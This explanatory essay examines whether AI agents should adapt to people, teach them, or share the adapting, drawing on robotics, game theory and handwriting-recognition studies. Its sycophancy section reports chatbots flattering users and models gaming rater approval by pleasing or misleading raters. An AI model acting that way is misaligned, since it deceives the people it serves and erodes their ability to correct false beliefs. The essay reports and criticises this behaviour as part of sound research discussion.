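# Whether AI agents should adapt to people, teach people, or share the adapting

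## What are the three ways to divide the work of adapting?

Human-AI co-adaptation is the process in which a person and an artificial agent, called partners, change their habits through repeated work together until they fit each other. An agent is an AI system or robot that works on a task with a person, such as a robot arm that passes parts to a mechanic or a program that drafts letters for someone to edit. The subject belongs partly to robotics, human-computer interaction and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, trace the first study of mutual adaptation between a person and an agent to 2002, when a person and a software character played a game of guessing each other's state of mind. Of the 77 studies they tabulated, 50 came out in the last five years they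 covered.

Engineers can build an agent that learns the person's ways, one that keeps its own ways and leaves the person to learn them, or one that shares the adapting with the person. Their choice affects how well the pair performs, what the person ends up knowing, how much control the person feels they have, and how easily they could work with a different partner later.

### What the partners have to agree on

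A household robot that empties the dishwasher for someone who cooks could store things by kind, with all the pans in one cupboard, or by use, with the frying pan next to the stove and the cake tin next to the oven. Either arrangement works if the cook looks where the robot puts things. Each is a convention, meaning a way to coordinate that has workable alternatives and helps only because both partners follow it.

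The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarizes his 1969 account of convention as "an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem". In the simplest example, two people want to have dinner together at either of two restaurants. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they turn up at the same place and 0 if they don't. Once both are in the habit of going to one restaurant, neither gains by going to the other alone. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls Lewis's view arguably still the standard one in philosophy, and illustrates it with greetings, such as handshakes in one group, bows in another and a kiss on the cheek in a third.

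Lewis's conditions require a convention to have an alternative that would also last if nearly everyone followed it, but the alternative need not be equally good. So a pair can be stuck in a convention that both partners would gladly exchange for a better one, because a partner who switches alone gets nothing.

Much of what an agent has to learn is determined by the task, not by convention. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) separates behaviour that the rules of a task force on everyone from behaviour that a particular pair has settled on. In one of the paper's games, two players independently choose one of four levers, and they score only if they pull the same lever and it carries a prize. When only one lever carries a prize, any sensible pair ends up pulling it. When two levers do, the one a pair uses depends on that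 pair's history. An agent that moves to a new partner can keep what it learned about the first situation but has to start again on the second. In the kitchen, sharp knives go out of a toddler's reach whoever is cooking, but the frying pan can go wherever the people cooking together are used to keeping it.

Partners can rely heavily on conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measured them in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on limited hints from each other. In 425 games from a public website, people's plays failed about 26 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints would predict. The paper attributes the difference to conventions, but acknowledges that a partner who simply hints at playable cards would also produce a difference. The players came from a community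 that publishes and teaches its own system, so casual players may rely on conventions less. Conventions also fail when an agent meets a partner it did not train with.

### Following, leading and mutual adaptation

Suppose the cook has always stored things by kind, and the robot arrives with a program for storing them by use.

In following, or one-way adaptation, the agent changes its behaviour to fit the person's. For example, a kitchen robot records where the cook keeps the pans and puts them back there. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) gives factory assembly as a natural setting for this approach. Tolerances and completion times are well defined, but each mechanic decides much of the remaining detail. The robot therefore takes the mechanic's preference as its own objective and only has to learn what that preference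 is.

When the agent leads, it keeps to its own way of working, or teaches it, and the person changes. For example, the robot keeps putting the frying pan by the stove until the cook reaches for it there. Nikolaidis and colleagues argue for such robots because a robot may have information the person lacks, and a robot that always defers never uses it. An agent can also lead without anyone planning it. If a robot has one fixed routine and cannot learn another, the cook has to do all the adapting.

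In mutual adaptation both partners change, each in response to the other. The robot stores by use for a few days, but if the cook keeps returning the pan to the old cupboard, the robot starts putting it there too. Nikolaidis and colleagues found that people differ a great deal in their willingness to switch, so a robot has to learn how willing its partner is as they work together. In one of their examples, a person uses a joystick to steer an assistive arm towards the left of two bottles, while the robot's program rates the right one as the better goal. The arm first moves straight ahead, which commits it to neither. If the person's joystick movements come to match the robot's, the arm goes to the right-hand bottle, but if the person keeps pushing left, it goes left.

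Both partners can change and still be mismatched. If the robot starts putting the pan in the cook's cupboard on the same day that the cook starts looking for it by the stove, the cook still won't find it.

### Who changes, how fast, and who pays

Each of the three designs determines who changes, but not how fast the change happens or who bears the burden of it.

In *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration*, Holter and El-Assady (2024) built a scheme for classifying human-AI systems from the literature and interviews with nine researchers. In this scheme, the one adapting can be the human, the AI or both. They deliberately left out "none" because they assumed that a person always learns something by using a system. That seems right, and it means that even someone working with a perfectly obedient robot learns, if only that the robot obeys. But that person does not have to change how they do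 the task.

The speed at which a machine adapts also affects the outcome. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports an experiment that isolates this effect. Twenty people moved a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their input and on a hidden number that a machine adjusted to minimize a different quantity. The person's goal and the machine's were neither aligned nor opposed. The researchers changed only the machine's speed of adjustment, testing seven speeds. At the slowest, people and machine settled where neither could do better by changing only their own input. At the fastest, they settled on the outcome a person would choose knowing how the machine would respond (game theorists call the person the leader in this case). This outcome was better for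 the person than the one at the slowest speed.

In the encyclopedia's example of a dropped telephone call, coordinating benefits both people but benefits one more. If both call back, they get a busy signal, and if both wait, neither gets a call, so one has to call while the other waits. The caller pays for the call and gets a payoff of 1, while the other gets 2. Both prefer this to the 0 they would get if they failed to connect, but each would rather the other called.

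A partner can end up worse off without adapting. If neither a cook nor the cook's robot will change, the cook is worse off at every meal. Both partners can also adapt while only one of them benefits. In a third experiment, with new participants, Chasnov and colleagues had the machine adjust the rule by which it answered the person's movements. The machine tried two slightly different rules, compared how well each met its own objective, and shifted towards the better one. Over repeated trials, the outcome moved close to the machine's optimum and left the person worse off, although people were still responding as well as they could to the bar in front of them. The researchers had given the machine an objective separate from the person's, which a kitchen robot would not normally have. The pair still fits the definition of mutual adaptation, which does not require a fair split of the benefits.

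### Fifty rounds, worked through

To compare the designs, suppose a person and an AI agent play 50 rounds, and in each round each of them uses either way A (storing by kind) or way B (storing by use). The pair earns 8 if both use A, 10 if both use B, and 0 if they don't match. The person starts with A. Half of people are switchers, who after any mismatched round switch to B with probability 0.5 and stay there. The other half never switch. This probability is the person's adaptability, written α, which Nikolaidis and colleagues include in a model of people who remember only the recent past. Here α is 0.5 for switchers and 0 for everyone else.

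An agent that follows uses A throughout and earns 50 × 8 = 400, whoever its partner is.

An agent that always insists on B is certain to lose the first round. With a switcher, the expected number of mismatched rounds is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2. The remaining 48 rounds earn 10 points each, for an expected total of 480. With a person who never switches, the agent earns 0, so the average across the two is 240.

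A third agent holds to B for three rounds and from round 4 onwards matches whatever the person chooses. With a switcher there are four possible courses of events:

| The switcher | Probability | The pair earns |
|---|---|---|
| goes over to B after round 1 | 0.5 | 49 × 10 = 490 |
| goes over to B after round 2 | 0.25 | 48 × 10 = 480 |
| goes over to B after round 3 | 0.125 | 47 × 10 = 470 |
| is still using A in round 4 | 0.125 | 47 × 8 = 376 |

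These average 470.75 when weighted by their probabilities. With a person who never switches, the agent loses three rounds and then earns 47 × 8 = 376. The average over both kinds of people is about 423, which is 23 points more than following earns and 183 more than insisting earns.

Three rounds is the best length for the trial. Holding to B for one round gives 416.5 on average, for two 422.5, and for four about 421.8. A fourth round lowers the average because each failed round makes it less likely that the person is a switcher. Someone still using A in round 4 has only a one in nine chance of being a switcher, which is too small to justify losing another round.

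The ranking depends on the numbers, though. With everything else unchanged, the three-round trial beats following only if the pair plays at least 24 rounds, because a shorter partnership leaves too little time to make up the early losses. B must also earn more than about 8.9 points a round, against A's 8, and slightly more than a quarter of people must be switchers. Insisting on B beats following once more than five people in six are switchers, but it beats the trial only at about 98 in 100. If half of people never switch, insisting averages at most 5 points a round, so it stays behind following however many rounds the pair plays.

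The averages also combine gains for some pairs with losses for others. Compared with a following agent, the trial raises the score by about 71 points when the person switches and lowers it by 24 when the person doesn't, so the pairs that never switch lose points while the agent finds out who will. The score also leaves out the effort of changing a habit. If the effort of switching to B were equivalent to losing about 53 points, the trial would have no average advantage over following.

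### What researchers have studied

*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and recorded who adapted to whom in each. In 8, the AI adapted to the person, for instance by learning a writer's preferences from their edits. In 12, the person adapted to the AI. In 7, both adapted, including a system that drafted consensus statements for a group whose positions shifted in turn. In the remaining 23, which were single-shot designs, neither adapted.

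The 12 works document people changing around an AI system, rather than agents built to lead. Sometimes the change is for the worse, as when repeated exposure to the system's advice erodes the knowledge that made a person useful alongside it. The 23 need similar caution. If Holter and El-Assady are right that people always learn something from using a system, a single-shot study does not show that its participants failed to adapt, because it gave them no time to do so.

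The counts also don't measure how common each design is, because Moghaddam and Alipour set out to cover the range of mechanisms and stopped searching when further works added no new category. Kumar and colleagues used different criteria and got very different results. Of the 82 papers they examined, 69 described two-way adaptation, 5 described one-way adaptation, 4 described both, and 4 did not specify which. The two-way majority is unsurprising, since they had searched for co-learning and mutual adaptation. They also found that researchers used "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, and that in a few papers researchers claimed mutual adaptation but described change on only one side.

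Both reviews find limited evidence on conventions. Many of the studies that Kumar and colleagues collected had few participants, and 15 had fewer than ten. Only 11 of the 50 works in the 2026 review followed people beyond a single episode, and one episode is seldom long enough for a pair to form a habit, let alone change one.

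## What happens when the agent follows the person?

An agent that follows a person has to work out what the person wants, often from the person's actions alone. Engineers call this goal inference. The agent starts with a list of possible goals and a probability for each. As the person acts, the agent raises the probability of the goals that would explain the action, lowers the others, and helps with the goal that is now most likely.

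### From actions to goals

Suppose a kitchen robot knows that its cook makes pancakes, muffins and omelettes equally often. The cook takes out the flour. The robot's model of cooks gives this action a probability of 0.6 if the cook is making pancakes or muffins, and 0.05 if the cook is making an omelette. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's old probability by the probability of the action under that goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Pancakes and muffins now have a probability of 48% each, and the omelette has 4%. Next the cook takes out the muffin tin, an action with a probability of 0.4 if the cook is making muffins and 0.02 otherwise. The probability of muffins rises to 95%, and the robot can turn on the oven.

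How well a robot infers a person's goal depends on its model of how people act. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) uses a common model in which the probability of a step is proportional to exp(β × V). V is the value of where the step leads for someone with a given goal, and it rises as the person gets closer to that goal. β represents how reliably people choose good steps. If β is 0, all steps are equally likely whatever the goal, so the robot learns nothing about the goal by watching. If β is very large, mistakes are treated as so unlikely that a single odd step can make the robot nearly rule out the right goal.

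Liu and colleagues tested this kind of inference on 196 people recruited online. Each person moved a cartoon figure around a screen, sharing five or six tasks with a virtual robot. Either partner could do some of the tasks alone, while others needed both partners at once. Everyone worked with three robots. The fixed robot planned at the start and replanned only when its plan became unworkable. The reactive robot replanned each time the person reached a task, and the predictive robot replanned while the person was still on the way. For half the participants, the predictive robot received the person's choice of task directly. For the other half, it had to infer the choice from the figure's curved path, and its inference was wrong about 27% of the time.

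The reactive robot's teams finished 0.52 seconds sooner than the fixed robot's. Prediction from movement saved another 0.47 seconds, and prediction with perfect knowledge saved 0.69. These gains are small, but the rounds were short, and the timer stopped while people chose their next task. Teams were faster partly because the partners got in each other's way less. The person and the fixed robot went for the same one-person task 18.1% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the robot that predicted from movement.

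On a seven-point scale, people rated the reactive robot 0.72 points above the fixed one, and the robot that predicted from movement 0.91 points above the reactive one. People also said every nine rounds which robot they preferred, and the share choosing the predictive robot grew as the experiment went on.

This is good early evidence that following the person works better than ignoring them. It is weaker evidence that following works better than leading, because the fixed robot had nothing to teach and didn't try to explain its plan. Liu and colleagues doubt that adapting helps everywhere, and mention factories that schedule work in advance.

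### Ambiguous, changing and open-ended goals

In the kitchen example, the flour left pancakes and muffins equally likely. A robot that only watches has to wait until the cook does something that shows which one it is. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, by Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), the robot acts to find out sooner. For each situation the pair could reach, it predicts the person's next action under every candidate goal and adds up how much the predictions differ. It then plans a few steps ahead, weighing progress on the task against the chance of reaching a situation where the differences are large. It might fetch the eggs and milk, which both recipes need, and leave the cook to choose between the frying pan and the muffin tin. In a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, the method identified goals earlier and more accurately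 than the methods the researchers compared it with. The robot still serves the cook's goal, but it begins to influence the order in which the cook does things.

That method assumes that people don't change their minds. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. Its robot keeps several selections of the person's past actions, each limited to actions that might still matter. If none fits a known recipe, the robot concludes that the goal has changed and looks for earlier steps that are still useful. In one demonstration, a researcher started making a berry smoothie but then put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender, and the robot switched to helping with a fruit parfait. In tests with simulated people across 870 pairs of recipes, the robot recovered from a switch faster than an older method that relied on watching alone. The physical test involved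 only one person, who was a member of the research team.

Sometimes the quickest way to learn a person's goal is to ask. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), the robot combines what the person does with what they say, and asks a question when its uncertainty outweighs a penalty for interrupting. The penalty is highest just after a question and falls with time, which keeps the robot from asking too often. In effect, the robot compares the penalty with its uncertainty as a share of the maximum possible. When pancakes and muffins are equally likely at 48% each, that share is about 76%. After the muffin tin appears, it is about 20%. If the penalty were 0.5, the robot would ask in the first case and keep working in the second.

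A list of recipes still covers only a small part of what people might want. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible designs. The assistant cannot see the intended design, but it earns the same reward as the builder, so it does well only by finding out what the builder wants. With a simulated builder, the assistant cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158, and the pair completed about 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the builder alone. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built the walls too high and a player knocked out one block, the assistant removed the rest of the extra blocks.

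### Fitting one person or fitting people in general

An agent can also avoid much of this work by learning what most people want. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments, with 54 participants in total, that show when adapting to the individual brings a further benefit. Participants searched a simulated town for gunmen while an automated adviser recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds, and meeting a gunman without it meant losing health, so the right choice depended on how much a participant cared about time and health. One version of the adviser assumed that the participant shared its priorities, a second learned the participant's priorities but still followed its own, and a third learned the participant's priorities and adopted them.

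When the adviser started from an average of earlier participants' priorities, adopting each person's own priorities brought no apparent benefit. When it started without that information, adopting the person's priorities raised trust and made people think the team was doing better, but the team's measured performance stayed the same. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports the same benefit to trust and perceived performance when the robot lacks good prior information, and *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2024) also found that people trusted a robot most when it adopted their preferences. People seem to like an agent that follows them, but that is weak evidence that following them helped.

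In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted an agent to a population rather than to any individual. They collected 3,456 short games in which one person played a pedestrian and another played a driver as both approached a crossing. Players earned points for going first and lost points for changing speed, and both lost many points if they collided. The 96 participants never knew whom they were playing, so no pair could develop its own habits.

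The researchers compared good games with bad ones and drew out three principles: the outcome should become clear early, one player should press ahead while the other gives way, and the player with the better position should usually go first. They added these principles to a language model's instructions, then trained a smaller, faster program to copy the model's decisions so that it could play with people in real time. Teams of a person and this program scored nearly four times as much as teams whose program had only a description of the game, and 43% more than pairs of people had scored in the original games.

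Programs trained to imitate the human games scored lower in simulated games than the program with the principles. The one trained only on the best games did worse than those trained on a wider mix, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it never learned how to recover from a bad start. Giving way also worked less well than following norms. A program told to put safety first scored lower with people than the program with the principles, which took its turn when it had the advantage.

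Norms let an agent work with a stranger immediately, which goal inference cannot do, but they don't help where people differ. However much data the robot has about other kitchens, it won't know where this cook keeps the frying pan, and an agent adapted to the majority will work badly for some people.

### Preserving the person's mistakes

In the fifty-round example, the agent that followed the person got 8 points a round when 10 were available, because an agent that aims to match a person's habit has no incentive to look for a better one.

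Goal inference uses β to allow for occasional poor steps, but it treats them as random slips. A consistent mistake therefore looks the same as a preference when the robot has only the person's actions to go on. If a cook adds too much salt at every meal because of a misprinted recipe, the robot concludes that the cook likes salty food and may then add the salt itself.

One response is for the agent to act on what people want rather than on what they order. Bhat and colleagues describe simulations by Milli and colleagues, who compared a robot that obeyed every command with one that acted on its estimate of the person's preferences. Strict obedience was the wrong policy when the person was imperfectly rational. Acting on estimated preferences helps with a cook who reaches for the wrong jar once, but it doesn't help much with the misprinted recipe, because there the estimate is wrong too. The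 robot would need another source of information, such as a correct copy of the recipe or the cook's answer to a question.

### Losing the second opinion

People often consult a partner to find out whether they are wrong. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and asks an adviser who is right 80% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs. If the adviser agrees, the chance that their answer is right rises to about 90%. But it stays at 70% if the adviser always agrees, because the person would have heard the same reply whether they were right or wrong.

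People stop listening to an adviser who disagrees with them too often. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models this trade-off. In the model, people keep their own answer when they feel confident. When they feel unsure, they take the AI's advice with a probability equal to the share of their confident cases on which the AI agrees with them. They therefore judge the AI on the questions they think they can answer, and rely on it accordingly for the rest.

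Suppose a person gets half of the cases they are unsure about right, and an AI would get 80% of them right. If the AI disagrees with the person on 30% of the cases they are confident about, the person takes its advice on 70% of the unsure ones and gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71% of them right. If the AI disagrees on only 10% of the confident cases, the person takes its advice on 90% of the unsure ones and gets 77% right. Agreeing is therefore useful, but training a single AI to agree more can make it less accurate where the person needs help. Amin and colleagues prove for a simple class of models that, where the two aims conflict, each further gain in agreement reduces accuracy by a larger amount as the AI approaches the best possible agreement.

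The proposed solution is to train two AIs. The aligned AI learns to give the answers people give when they are confident, and the complementary AI learns to be accurate where people are unsure. For each case, a program passes on the advice of whichever AI is more confident. The test used pictures of everyday objects, which people recognize easily, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse. A simulated person working alone was right 65.1% of the time.

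| Kind of AI | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single AI trained for the team's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between aligned and complementary | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The aligned AI left the person worse off than having no AI. It presumably won the person's trust on the objects and then gave poor advice on the dogs. The switching AI gave the best team result, although it would have done better if the person had accepted all its advice.

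Amin and colleagues simulated people's answers from a pilot study of 500 images and used their model to decide when a person would accept the AI's suggestion, so no one in this test received advice. The results show what would happen if people behaved as the model assumes, and they depend heavily on the assumption that a confident person never changes their answer. Under that assumption, contradicting a confident person can only lose trust. But real people sometimes change a confident answer when someone gives them a good reason. In those cases, an AI that agrees with them whenever they are sure will leave uncorrected the mistakes they are least likely to find themselves.

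### Sycophancy

A chatbot that follows the person can become sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, because the update had made it too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a related weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give responses that human raters prefer. Raters can misjudge what helps them, so a model can earn a good rating by pleasing or misleading them. The researchers argue that their Minecraft assistant has no such incentive, because its reward depends on whether the house matches the design, not on whether the builder approves.

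*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested the effects on people, and its title states the conclusion. In one experiment, 800 people talked with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The sycophantic condition was fairly realistic, since the researchers found that leading commercial models endorsed people's actions about as often as the version told to approve. The other condition was harsher than a frank friend would be. A difference between the two groups could therefore come partly from blanket disapproval, and the experiment cannot show how people would respond to a chatbot that judged each case on its merits.

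A chatbot can flatter people about facts as well as about moral questions, where approval is partly a matter of opinion. For *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), researchers recruited 557 people to try to discover a rule while talking with a chatbot. They compared confirming feedback, disconfirming feedback and the replies of an unmodified GPT model. They expected confirming feedback to raise people's confidence more than disconfirming feedback, even among those who never found the rule. In line with earlier studies, they expected the unmodified model to raise confidence too. Their concern was that this is worse than an unhelpful answer, because someone who has grown surer of a wrong rule has less reason to keep looking for the right one.

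### Following goals and style, but not beliefs

A defender of following can reply that none of this requires an agent to agree with anyone. The kitchen robot can cook the dish the cook wants, put the pans where the cook likes them and speak as briefly as the cook prefers. It can still report that the chicken is undercooked, because that does not depend on the cook's preferences. An agent also does not have to adopt the priorities or beliefs it learns about. The second adviser in the experiments by Bhat and colleagues learned people's priorities and used them to predict what people would do, but kept its own priorities. A chatbot could likewise work out what someone believes in order to explain clearly why it is false.

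This seems right as a principle. A simple way to check whether an agent follows it is to give the agent the same factual question twice, once from a person who states an opinion and once from a person who doesn't. The tone, length and examples may differ, but the answer should stay the same.

This distinction is harder to maintain in practice. People's actions reflect both their goals and their beliefs, so an agent that learns from actions can pick up a false belief while trying to learn a goal, as the robot did with the salt. Requests about style can also affect content. Someone who asks for encouragement about a business plan may want a kinder tone, or may not want to hear about its flaws. And if people trust an AI less each time it contradicts them, an honest agent will lose some of its influence over the people who most need correcting. It can reduce that loss by explaining its reasons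 and not raising trivial disagreements, but keeping quiet about the undercooked chicken to preserve the cook's trust would leave the cook at risk of illness.

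## What is gained when the agent leads and teaches?

An agent that leads can correct a habit that a following agent would copy. If the robot has the right recipe, it can show the cook how much salt to use. But the person then has to change, so the improvement must be worth the effort. Suppose a cook loses a total of five minutes getting used to how a robot arranges the kitchen, then saves ten seconds at every meal. The cook makes up the lost time after 30 meals and saves time from then on. In the fifty-round example, a willing partner lost two rounds on average when the agent insisted on the better way, and did better in the other 48.

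A leading agent may also be easier to get used to, because it stays the same while the person learns. If the robot puts the frying pan by the stove every evening, the cook has one place to remember. If it keeps revising its guess about where the cook would like the pan, it may move the pan after the cook has learned where to find it.

### Holding, telling and teaching

An agent can lead by holding to one way of working until the person adjusts, as when the robot keeps putting the pan by the stove. It can also tell the person what to do, for instance by asking the cook to leave the pan by the stove. Or it can teach a skill that the person keeps, such as judging when a pan is hot enough for pancakes.

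When the robot is away for repair, a cook who can judge the heat of a pan can still do so on any stove. A cook who has adjusted to the robot's arrangement has a habit that suits one kitchen, and one who has followed instructions may have no habit at all. These cases overlap, since someone who hears the same instruction every evening will probably learn it.

### Insisting silently and giving instructions

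An agent can hold to its choice without speaking, but the person then has to work out what it is trying to do. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) tested whether speaking helps. In an online experiment, 151 participants chose which way to turn a table that they and a robot were carrying out of a room, and watched the result on video. It was better to turn the table so that the robot faced the door, because otherwise the robot's sensors could not detect the exit accurately. The experiment started the table at a slight angle that made the worse way look closer. When the person and the robot pushed in opposite directions, the table did not move.

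One version of the robot disagreed only by pushing. Another could also give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise". A third could say it thought it knew the best way to do the task. All three estimated how willing the person was to switch, and gave way to people who seemed set on their own choice. The robot that gave commands separately estimated how readily the person yielded to a push and how readily they obeyed a command.

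The researchers valued the better way at 20 points and the worse way at 15, and each step of delay reduced a result's value by 10%. The better way is still worth 20 × 0.9² = 16.2 points after two steps of delay, but after three it is worth 14.6, less than the worse way done without delay. The agent therefore gains by insisting on the better way only if the person accepts it within two steps.

With the silent robot, 60% of people changed to the better way. With the robot that could give commands, all of them did, though some switched before it had spoken. People rated these two robots as equally trustworthy. With the robot that claimed to know best, 79% changed, but the difference from the silent robot could be due to chance. The researchers could not show that this robot kept people's trust, and one participant complained that "he thinks that he knows better than me". In a follow-up, the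 robot dropped "I think" from its claim and 90% changed, but that increase could also be due to chance.

The study does not show that robots should give orders without explaining them, because "I think I know the best way" is hardly a reason and gave people nothing to check. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that the robot might have done better to explain that its camera could not see the door. People obeyed the robot's commands, but the study covered only one task, so we don't know whether they would have chosen the better way the next time without a command. For repeated tasks, the researchers suggest that it may sometimes be better to let people watch the robot miss the exit and draw their own conclusion.

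An agent that can give instructions must also judge when the person should be the one to adapt. *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents such an agent for Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. A fast program checks about seven times a second whether the partners' plans conflict, such as when both are heading into the same narrow passage. If they do, a slower language model, GPT-4o, compares the detours open to each partner and picks the shortest one that avoids a collision. The agent then either takes the detour itself or asks the person to wait at a particular spot.

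Thirty-two volunteers judged the agent's advice in 20 situations and found it reasonable and consistent in nearly 75% of them. In some of the others, the volunteers disagreed about who should give way, so there was no single right answer. The agent also scored higher than simpler agents in the game, but its partner there was a script that never adapted or communicated. Those scores therefore reflect how well the agent gave way to its partner, and are not evidence that people would cook faster with its instructions.

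### Learning to write for a machine

In the 1990s, Apple designed its Newton handheld computer to adapt to its owner by reading ordinary handwriting. Palm instead created Graffiti, a simplified alphabet for owners of its handheld computers to learn. O'Reilly's *Typing Without a Keyboard*, a guide to Palm's machine, says the designers chose to "train you to understand it".

Ordinary handwriting is hard for a computer partly because many letters take several strokes. An "l" becomes a "t" when the writer crosses it, so the software has to guess whether a letter is finished. The first Newton relied heavily on a limited vocabulary to make these guesses. *Neural networks provide robust character recognition for Newton PDAs* reports that this led to a stream of seemingly random word substitutions. In Graffiti, each letter is a single stroke, so the letter ends when the pen leaves the screen. Most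 strokes resemble ordinary capitals, but an A, for example, has no crossbar.

In *The Immediate Usability of Graffiti*, MacKenzie and Zhang (1997) tested how much effort it took to learn Graffiti. They recruited 25 people who had never used a pen computer. The participants studied a chart of the alphabet for one minute, then wrote all 26 letters five times from memory. They wrote the letters again after five minutes of practice, and once more a week later without further practice.

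| Letters recognised correctly | After one minute with the chart | After five minutes' practice | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All letters, weighted by their frequency in English | 85.5% | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| V | 36.0% | 92.0% | 80.8% |
| X | 47.2% | 96.0% | 78.4% |

After six minutes of learning, people remembered most letters for at least a week, though V and X were harder to retain. A week after practising, four participants made no mistakes, while one's accuracy had dropped from 97% to 81%.

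MacKenzie and Zhang compared Graffiti with a Microsoft program for reading printed letters, and did not test the Newton. In an earlier study, the Microsoft program had stayed at about 92% accuracy throughout a 20-minute session. The comparison favours Graffiti, but participants in that study copied phrases, while the Graffiti users only wrote the alphabet in capitals. The Graffiti test also left out numbers, punctuation and other symbols, which an owner would have to learn too.

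The errors suggest why a fixed alphabet is quick to learn. People who finished a U with a downward stroke, as many do in ordinary writing, always got an H. Someone who sees the same wrong letter each time can find the cause and stop adding the stroke. *Unpredictability and Recognition Systems* (2006) quotes Jeff Hawkins, who designed Graffiti, making this argument in his book *On Intelligence*. When ordinary handwriting recognition fails, he wrote, "you don't know why", whereas a wrong letter in Graffiti means the writer made a mistake. He was promoting his own design, and some of those mistakes were good handwriting, but a person can still correct a predictable error by changing one movement and can do little about a random one.

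The Newton failed and Palm sold millions, but their sales are poor evidence of which approach to handwriting was better. In Pen Computing's *Jeff Hawkins*, Hawkins calls the Newton's handwriting problem "kind of a red herring" and says the machine had so many other faults that it would have failed anyway. Palm's device was also small and cheap, and it exchanged data easily with a desktop computer.

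Apple's approach improved, too. In Shinyverse's *Apple-Newton Handwriting Recognition*, the technical lead of the Newton's second recogniser calls it a vast improvement on an "abysmal" first version. He is judging his own work, though he says that many users agreed. Yaeger, Webb and Lyon (1998) explain in *Combining Neural Networks and Context-Driven Search for Online, Printed Handwriting Recognition* that they at first restricted the second recogniser to hand printing, so that lifts of the pen would separate the strokes. People therefore had to avoid joined-up writing, though they no longer had to learn an alphabet.

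Graffiti was not necessarily the best alphabet to learn, either. An older one, Unistrokes, gives the most common letters the simplest strokes, so that E, A, T, I and R are straight lines, but few of its letters look like ordinary ones. In *Graffiti vs. Unistrokes*, Castellucci and MacKenzie (2008) had five people use Graffiti and another five use Unistrokes for twenty sessions of about 15 minutes. Both groups began at about 4 words a minute. By the end, the Graffiti group wrote 11.4 and the Unistrokes group 15.8. The Unistrokes group also made corrections far more often than the Graffiti group at first, but less often by the end.

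With only ten people, the difference in average speed between the groups was not statistically significant, but the difference in how they improved over time was. The result is still a reason to be cautious about short tests, because a five-minute trial favours whatever resembles what people already know, and the benefit of a harder lesson may take weeks to appear.

### Skills that work without the teacher

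Graffiti taught people to operate a machine, but an agent can also teach people to do a task themselves. In *Assistive Teaching of Motor Control Tasks to Humans*, Srivastava, Bıyık and colleagues (2022) point out that a car that parks itself doesn't improve the driver's own parking and may leave the driver dependent on it. They built a program that teaches instead, and tried it on two unfamiliar tasks, parking a simulated car with a joystick and writing Balinese characters with a mouse or trackpad.

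The program cuts recordings of an expert into short stretches of movement and groups similar stretches into skills, such as reversing or drawing a particular curve. The learner then attempts a few varied examples. If the expert used a skill in an example and the learner did not, the program lowers its estimate of the learner's ability in that skill. Finally, it builds drills that combine each of the learner's weakest skills with movements the expert often makes just before or after it.

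In tests of writing (25 people) and parking (20 people), practising separate skills improved performance about 40% more than practising whole examples. Practising pieces of equal duration worked about as well as practising separate skills for writing but much worse for parking, so where the examples were cut mattered at least for parking. The evidence for tailoring drills to each person is weaker. Learners with individual drills improved more than those who practised common skills, but in both tasks the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

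Learners did not always judge the teaching well. In the parking task, they rated practice with common skills as more helpful than the individual drills, even though the drills produced larger average gains. The drills often made people practise reversing. In the final test, 53% of those who had done them tried to reverse into the space, as the expert would have done, compared with 27% of the others. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that the drills were frustrating because they focused on what people found hard. An agent that adjusted its teaching to suit learners' preferences might have dropped the reversing practice.

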